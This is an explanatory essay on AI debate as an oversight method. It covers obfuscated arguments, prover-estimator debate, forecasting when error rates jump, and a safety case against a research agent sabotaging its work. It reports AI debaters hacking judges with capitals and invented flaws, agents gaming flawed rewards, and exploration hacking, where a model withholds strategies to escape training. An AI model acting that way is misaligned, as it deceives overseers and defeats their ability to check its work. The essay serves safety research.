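These theorems suggest that researchers have been plotting error against the wrong variable. Under the sensitivity protocol, the chance of catching a wrong answer depends on ρ and the number of levels. Alice's ability doesn't appear in the formula, because Bob no longer has to find a flaw she has hidden. A much more capable Alice would be no harder to catch if she made the same kind of argument.

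A threshold can still appear, but it depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 debates about each answer, and ρ is 4:

| Levels of subclaims | Guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer in one debate | Guaranteed chance over 3,000 debates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 256 | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 95% |
| 6 | 1 in 4,096 | 52% |
| 7 | 1 in 16,384 | 17% |
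| 8 | 1 in 65,536 | 4% |

Tests on questions with up to four levels would find almost no errors, but at eight levels the protocol would guarantee very little. A developer could predict this steep change by counting the levels and calculating ρ, neither of which requires knowing the right answer.

The capability gap still matters indirectly, because the debaters have to keep splitting claims until the judge can decide one, and a less capable judge needs smaller pieces. If using a weaker judge adds two levels to a five-level argument, the guaranteed chance of catching a wrong answer falls from 95% to 17%. The same could happen with human judges as models begin to reason in ways that take longer to explain.

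The theorems also assume the judge is always right about the simple claims at the bottom. With five levels, a wrong answer might cause Alice to lose only about 3 of 3,000 debates. But if the judge errs on 1% of simple claims, an honest Alice would lose about 30. The developer would then need many more debates to tell the two cases apart, and even those wouldn't help with mistakes the judge makes every time.

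Some of the most important questions may also have no stable argument. A long mathematical proof fails if any step is wrong, and a security argument that requires every part of a system to be safe fails if any part is not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would work best if questions divided neatly into those two kinds, but nobody has shown that they do.

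So for debates under these protocols, the structure of the argument may predict failure better than the capability gap does. But nearly all the measured error rates come from ordinary debates, in which nobody checks whether an argument is too sensitive. The theorems don't cover those debates, so the gap may matter just as much there as it did without them.

### Have AI debaters used obfuscated arguments?

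Researchers have not yet reported an AI debater winning with an obfuscated argument, but hardly any study could have detected one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that debaters are likely to end up obfuscating in some settings, because the strategy emerged naturally in experiments where people debated physics questions. It isn't yet known whether training leads AI systems to the same strategy.

The training runs at Google DeepMind produced judge hacking instead. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers say critics pointed out specific mistakes when there were any, but also used capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

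The word limit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also left little room for obfuscation. The debaters didn't split claims into ever smaller subclaims, so a dishonest debater couldn't spread a flaw over hundreds of them. That no obfuscated arguments appeared in these runs is therefore only weak evidence that none would appear in longer debates.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the reading task with long stories, and had larger models decide the simple claims at the end. Neither role clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator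 gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium that exists in theory. The warning is fair, since the theorems describe what the best strategies achieve, not how a model would learn them. But the experiment is a poor test of the protocol because its models couldn't split claims sensibly. It also doesn't show whether prover-estimator debate stops obfuscation, because Guan and Hou did not measure obfuscation and kept the debates too shallow for it to arise.

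Obfuscation may also be absent because AI debaters haven't needed it. If capital letters and invented errors are enough to persuade a judge, a debater gains little from constructing a long argument with a hidden flaw. In that case, better judges could lead debaters to switch to obfuscation at a lower capability. In the illustration above, suppose a more careful judge cuts the win rate of ordinary false arguments from 15% to 5%. The measured error for weak debaters falls by two-thirds, but obfuscation becomes the better strategy at a capability of about 306 instead of 427. At a capability of 500, the error is 27% with either judge.

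## Would a threshold give warning before it is crossed?

If obfuscation can start to help debaters win while the measured error stays flat, a developer needs some other sign that the threshold is near. Nobody has observed AI debaters crossing such a threshold. The closest precedents are AI agents that learned to exploit a flawed reward and language models that gained new abilities as they grew. Some of those changes were abrupt, while others followed a curve closely enough for researchers to predict the next point.

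### Sudden and smooth failures under a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes to control traffic, set pandemic rules, dose insulin and play a video game. Each agent earned reward for something slightly different from what the researchers wanted. In one traffic simulation, they wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small models let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger models stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the highway, but lengthened the average commute because one car was stuck.

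Pan and colleagues studied nine flawed rewards. In five cases, true performance fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly as the agents changed their behaviour. Pan and colleagues say there was little warning and conclude that extrapolating trends can't catch every such failure. The reward rose quickly at the points where true performance fell suddenly. In debate, the equivalent would be a sudden rise in the proposer's win rate, which a developer could see without an answer key, but only after the threshold had been crossed.

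They also tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. The detectors worked well on some tasks, with an AUC as high as 0.89 (guessing would score 0.50). But every detector fell below 0.60 on at least one of the five tasks.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a much smoother pattern. They used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then ran best-of-n sampling on a language model, with a small reward model making the choice. As n grew, the true score of the chosen answer rose and then fell, following

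R = d(α − βd)

where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n) measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so results from a few sizes could predict the results for others.

The researchers chose this formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, and it then did well at predicting the results at n = 60,000. This was an advance prediction, but the extrapolation was shorter than the 60-fold increase in the number of answers suggests, because d grew only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

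Pan and colleagues made the agent more capable, while Gao and colleagues mainly made the judge more capable. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of the model being judged, and the larger one exploited the reward model about as much as the smaller one. With human judges, the debaters improve while the judge stays fixed, which is closer to the experiments in which Pan and colleagues found sudden changes.

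Even the smooth results had a threshold, because reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study found no explicit law for the amount of data. Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may no longer hold once models can.

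### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems, while those with 13 billion or more did much better than chance. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this improvement.

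Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring method. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. An improvement that looks gradual when researchers count correct digits therefore looks much more abrupt when they count only fully correct answers.

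"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that GPT-3 models improved smoothly when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. Small test sets also make improvement look sudden, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

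This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a turning point when it scored two sets of exam questions by the probability that models gave to the correct choice. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sharp changes in the probability of the correct next word or word fragment. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

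Chance can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers longer than any in their training data. They trained each model size from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, some runs learned the skill well and others failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size would have seen a sudden leap. Some runs learned the skill at sizes well below those at which most runs did.

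A developer who trains one pair of debaters at each level of capability could miss obfuscation in the same way. If debaters learned to obfuscate in 20% of training runs, a developer who did a single run would miss it 80% of the time, and would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

It is easier to find a measure that changes before a threshold is crossed than to use it to forecast the crossing. Wei and colleagues noticed that prediction loss improved on six tasks while the models' scores were still near chance, but they couldn't tell from this how large a model would have to be before its score rose.

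### What might move before the verdicts do

A debate verdict is an all-or-nothing score, so it may hide a gradual decline in the judge's understanding. The judge's stated probability that an answer is right could reveal it earlier. As an illustration, suppose the log-odds that a judge gives the right answer vary between questions with a standard deviation of 1, and their average falls by 1 each time the capability gap widens:

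| Average log-odds for the right answer | The same as a probability | Debate error | Errors expected in 128 debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0.003% | 0.004 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 16% | 20 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 64 |

A study that counted only errors would probably find none at the first two gaps, but the probability the judge assigned to the correct answer would decline steadily from the start. Measuring that decline would still require ground truth to establish which answer was correct, and the decline appears only if the judge becomes less sure as the arguments get harder to assess. That isn't guaranteed, since the most confident judges in the detective-story debates were right less than half the time.

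Researchers could also measure how often an honest debater finds flaws by planting a known mistake in arguments of 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps. This requires a record of where each mistake is, but no answer key for the original question, and the test can use longer arguments than debaters currently make. If the share of mistakes found drops sharply at 100 steps, the developer learns that long arguments are dangerous before any debater uses them to win. However, planted mistakes may be easier to find than the flaw in an obfuscated argument, which even the argument's author can't locate.

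Argument length is the easiest of these measures to record but the hardest to interpret, because debaters might write longer arguments if they are learning to obfuscate, if the questions are harder, or if the judge favours length. If the rules impose a word limit, length can't give any warning.

If debaters had no reason yet to try obfuscation, they would keep making the same kinds of argument in ordinary debates, the judge would stay as confident as before, and opponents would find the same share of flaws. These early-warning measures would then stay flat and be as misleading as a flat error rate.

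A developer can get around this by telling or training some debaters to obfuscate before it is their best strategy. In the earlier illustration, where ordinary false arguments win 15% of debates and obfuscation overtakes them at a capability of 427, debaters made to obfuscate would win as follows:

| Debater capability | Wins when made to obfuscate | Wins when free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 15% |
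| 200 | 2% | 15% |
| 300 | 5% | 15% |
| 400 | 12% | 15% |

The log-odds of winning by obfuscation rise by 1 at each step, and extending that trend predicts the threshold almost exactly. The debaters' ordinary results would give no sign of the threshold.

Real debaters won't follow such a tidy curve, and the method works only if researchers already know about the strategy and the models genuinely try. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* offers some support for the general idea, reporting that changing a few of a model's internal components could bring out an ability before it arose naturally.

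### How well can researchers forecast abrupt changes?

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small language models would learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Before a model can do this, it usually develops an internal component that attends to the previous word or symbol. Across 30 models with identical settings, when this component formed had a rank correlation of 0.98 with when the skill appeared. The component's formation gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run.

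The models' copying improved slightly before the jump, but this early improvement did not predict when the jump would happen (correlation −0.03). A rule based on training loss ranked the models as well as the internal component did, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected a change that was already under way.

Howe then tested the forecasting rule on new models without adjusting it. It predicted when the models would learn to copy, within a 300-step window, for all ten models with a different width and training text, and for nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language. In another experiment, Howe made the same internal component useful for a different purpose and prevented the models from learning to copy. The component still formed, so the rule gave a false alarm for all ten models. Also requiring a behavioural sign at the same time removed the false alarms.

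This shows that researchers can sometimes forecast an abrupt change if they know what has to come before it. But nobody has identified an internal precursor of obfuscated arguments. Any proposed warning sign would also have to be tested on debaters that can't obfuscate, because the same sign might come from ordinary skill at writing long arguments.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, addressed the different problem of predicting unwanted behaviours that are too rare to appear in a test but will appear among millions of uses. They estimated the probability, however small, that each request would produce the behaviour. They then extrapolated from the riskiest requests in a small sample to the riskiest in a larger one. If p is the probability for the riskiest of n requests, −ln p falls as a power of n.

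For example, suppose p is 1 in 10,000 for the riskiest of 100 requests and 1 in 1,000 for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests, p will be about 1 in 180 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 1 in 50 for the riskiest of 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. In their tests on the riskiest single request, the forecast was too low 34% of the time. A similar method could estimate how often debaters will try a rare tactic across many more questions. But it assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones and that the model stays the same, so it can't forecast what a more capable debater will do.

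### Testing a forecast before relying on it

A developer can check whether an error curve extrapolates by hiding the results at the largest gaps from whoever fits it. This is a backtest, and for debate it could work as follows:

1. Fix the judge, its instructions, the kind of question and the way the debaters are trained.
2. Measure the error at several small gaps, increasing the gap by improving the debaters.
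3. Choose a curve and write down its prediction for the next gap, with a margin and a rule for what counts as failure.
4. Measure the error at that gap, using several independently trained debaters.
5. Add the result to the data and repeat with a larger gap.

Writing the prediction down before seeing the result matters because a researcher who knows the result can nearly always find a curve that would have predicted it. In Wang's experiments on judge hacking, the predictor that looked best on the first results lost its advantage on new judges.

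The test also needs enough questions to detect a sudden rise in error. Suppose the judge errs in 10%, 12% and 14% of debates at gaps of 0, 100 and 200, so a straight line predicts 16% at a gap of 300. With 400 different questions at each gap, the 95% margin around that prediction is about 6 points, which allows for uncertainty in both the prediction and the new measurement. A measured error of 21% would therefore pass the test, even though error rose by 7 points over the last step instead of the predicted 2. With 4,000 questions at each gap, the margin would be about 2 points, and the same result would clearly fail.

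A run of correct predictions would be good evidence that the curve's form holds over the tested range, and would rule out many other curves that fit the early data equally well. It would also show that the debaters' abilities and the judge's weaknesses had changed gradually so far. But if the debaters had no reason to obfuscate anywhere in that range, all the predictions would have been correct for that same reason, and the next one could still be wrong.

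Past successes are also weaker evidence against rare breaks than they seem. Suppose each increase in the gap has the same unknown chance of revealing a break, and ten increases have revealed none. At 95% confidence, that chance could still be as high as 26%. After 20 increases without a break, it could be as high as 14%. A break may also become more likely as debaters improve, which would make past successes even weaker evidence.

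Howe's original rule predicted that the skill would appear a fixed number of steps after the precursor, and it passed two blind tests. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, the delay became 2.27 times as long. The first two tests had not shown that the delay was constant, because neither had changed the learning rate. A revised rule, which predicted that the skill would take about 1.19 times as long to appear as the precursor, then passed another blind test.

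Some backtests of debate should change the conditions as well as the capability gap, for example by using harder questions, longer arguments or debaters that have trained for longer. These changes are the most likely to make obfuscation useful, so passing such a test would be more reassuring than passing another at a slightly larger gap.

### Does advancing in small steps help?

If a developer increases debater capability in small steps and measures the error after each one, each forecast only has to extrapolate a short way. In the example above, the margin on the straight line's prediction is about 5 points at a gap of 300 and 16 points at a gap of 800. The developer could stop at the first failed prediction instead of discovering the problem at 800.

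Taking smaller steps creates more chances to make a mistake. Going from 200 to 800 in steps of 100 takes six steps. If each has an independent 5% chance of introducing a serious problem that the test misses, the chance that at least one does is 26%. The small steps are worthwhile only if a direct jump would be riskier than that. Adding steps can eventually do more harm than good, as with the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied.

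Gao and colleagues work out a related case, in which developers split training into k stages and build a new reward model from fresh human judgments at each one. Using a similar formula for reinforcement learning, they find that this raises the final true score by

β × d × ln k

Each doubling of k, the number of stages, helps by the same amount, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from 50 to 100. This pattern is expected to break down when the stages become very short. The formula also assumes that α and β are the same at every stage, meaning later models are no better at exploiting the reward model than earlier ones. This assumption would fail at a threshold.

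Small steps in capability keep each rise in error small if debaters start obfuscating as soon as it benefits them. In the earlier illustration, moving from a capability of 400 to 450 would then raise the error from 15% to 18%, while going straight to 800 would raise it to 88%. But if debaters discover obfuscation late, the error will jump however small the steps are. Developers could reduce this risk by making some debaters obfuscate at every step, rather than waiting for them to discover the strategy themselves.

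### What could an extrapolated error rate support?

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for an AI research agent shows how much work an error rate could do. In their plan, the agent works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. The argument that the agent won't sabotage the research has four main parts:

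| Claim | What a measured or extrapolated debate error rate could add | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Very little | Evidence that the models didn't avoid winning strategies during training |
| With those strategies, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | Evidence of how reliably judges decide simple claims | A proof that debate gives nearly the same result as examining the whole argument, and reasons to trust that result |
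| The agent's error rate stays low while it is in use | A starting value for comparison | Continued training during deployment |
| The company can tolerate that many errors | A number for the calculation | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

Buhl and colleagues would give trial debates the modest role of showing that human judgments are not systematically wrong, by comparing verdicts with known answers in subjects such as mathematics. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable.

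Random mistakes are expected to cancel out during training, so only systematic ones threaten the argument. An ordinary debate error rate counts both kinds together. A judge who errs on 5% of questions through lapses of attention may be good enough for training, but if the judge errs on 5% of questions by always falling for a particular trick, the debaters can learn to use that trick. Having several judges decide the same debates would help distinguish the two kinds of mistake, although it would not reveal a bias that all the judges share.

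The safety case also depends on the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong, which differs from the share of verdicts that are wrong. A critic that gets sound answers rejected, like the one in the Qwen experiment, raises the share of wrong verdicts but not the share of wrong outputs. A developer would therefore need separate forecasts for how often the judge rejects sound answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

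The evidence is weakest for the claim about training. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some highly rewarded strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For instance, a debater might never use some strong counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them. A backtest can't rule this out, because a model that holds back at every capability gap would produce a smooth, reassuring curve. One check they propose is to keep training the critic while the agent stays fixed. If the agent's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back.

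A small mistake in an extrapolated rate can greatly change the estimated chance of sabotage. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions before the developer resets the datacentre, and sabotage would need at least 20 bad ones. If each action independently has a 1% chance of being bad, the chance of reaching 20 is about 0.3%, but if the true rate is 2%, it is about 53%. An agent that coordinated its bad actions could do more harm, so Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, then argue that sabotage would need more errors than the agent could make. Anyone relying on an extrapolated rate should use the top of its range in this calculation, not the central estimate.

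They don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. Their plan also covers only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable. Where a single bad action could be disastrous, knowing the average error rate would offer little protection, even if the rate extrapolated well.

### Returning no answer

A developer who can't predict the error on some questions could have the protocol return no answer to them. Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate does this when an argument isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the protocol can't distinguish correct but unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both.

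They give the example of an AI system that writes a large piece of software. If the code contains a bug that nobody can locate, the estimator can still give low probabilities to the claims that each part works. To win, the prover has to supply enough tests to show that the code as a whole probably works, even if any one test is unconvincing. The prover needs only one stable argument, so training should encourage it to look for one. If none exists, the developer gets no answer, but the code with the hidden bug isn't approved either.

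Declining questions with unstable arguments loses more answers when such questions are more common. Suppose half of 1,000 questions have stable arguments, and the error rate is 4% on those and 20% on the others. Answering everything gives 120 wrong answers. Declining the unstable half reduces that to 20, but leaves 500 questions unanswered. If just 10% of the questions have stable arguments, the error rate on the answered questions is still 4%, but the developer gets only 100 answers.

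The plan for the research agent ends with a similar trade-off. A checking model debates the finished paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. With five independent debates, a false paper that has a 20% chance of passing each one would pass all five only 0.03% of the time, while a sound paper with a 95% chance would pass all five 77% of the time. But the debates aren't really independent, because an obfuscated flaw that gets past the checking model and the judges once may well do so every time.

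Prover-estimator debate also provides a warning sign that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. At the end of successful training, the prover's average score should be at least 1/ρ^(L + 1), where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is and L is the number of levels of subclaims. If the average is lower, training has failed. A high average shows that the prover is usually right only if the estimator is playing well, because a dishonest prover could also score highly against a weak estimator.

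With ρ = 4 and five levels, the required average is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024 points per debate. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 across debates, the developer would need about 67 million debates to measure that average with a standard error of 5% of its value. The sign is therefore much more practical for shallow arguments than for deep ones.

The share of questions that get no answer is far easier to measure. If it rises as a developer moves to harder questions, stable arguments are becoming rarer or the prover is failing to find them. In the example above, the error rate among answered questions stays at 4% while the share answered falls from 50% to 10%, so a developer who tracked only the error rate would miss the change.
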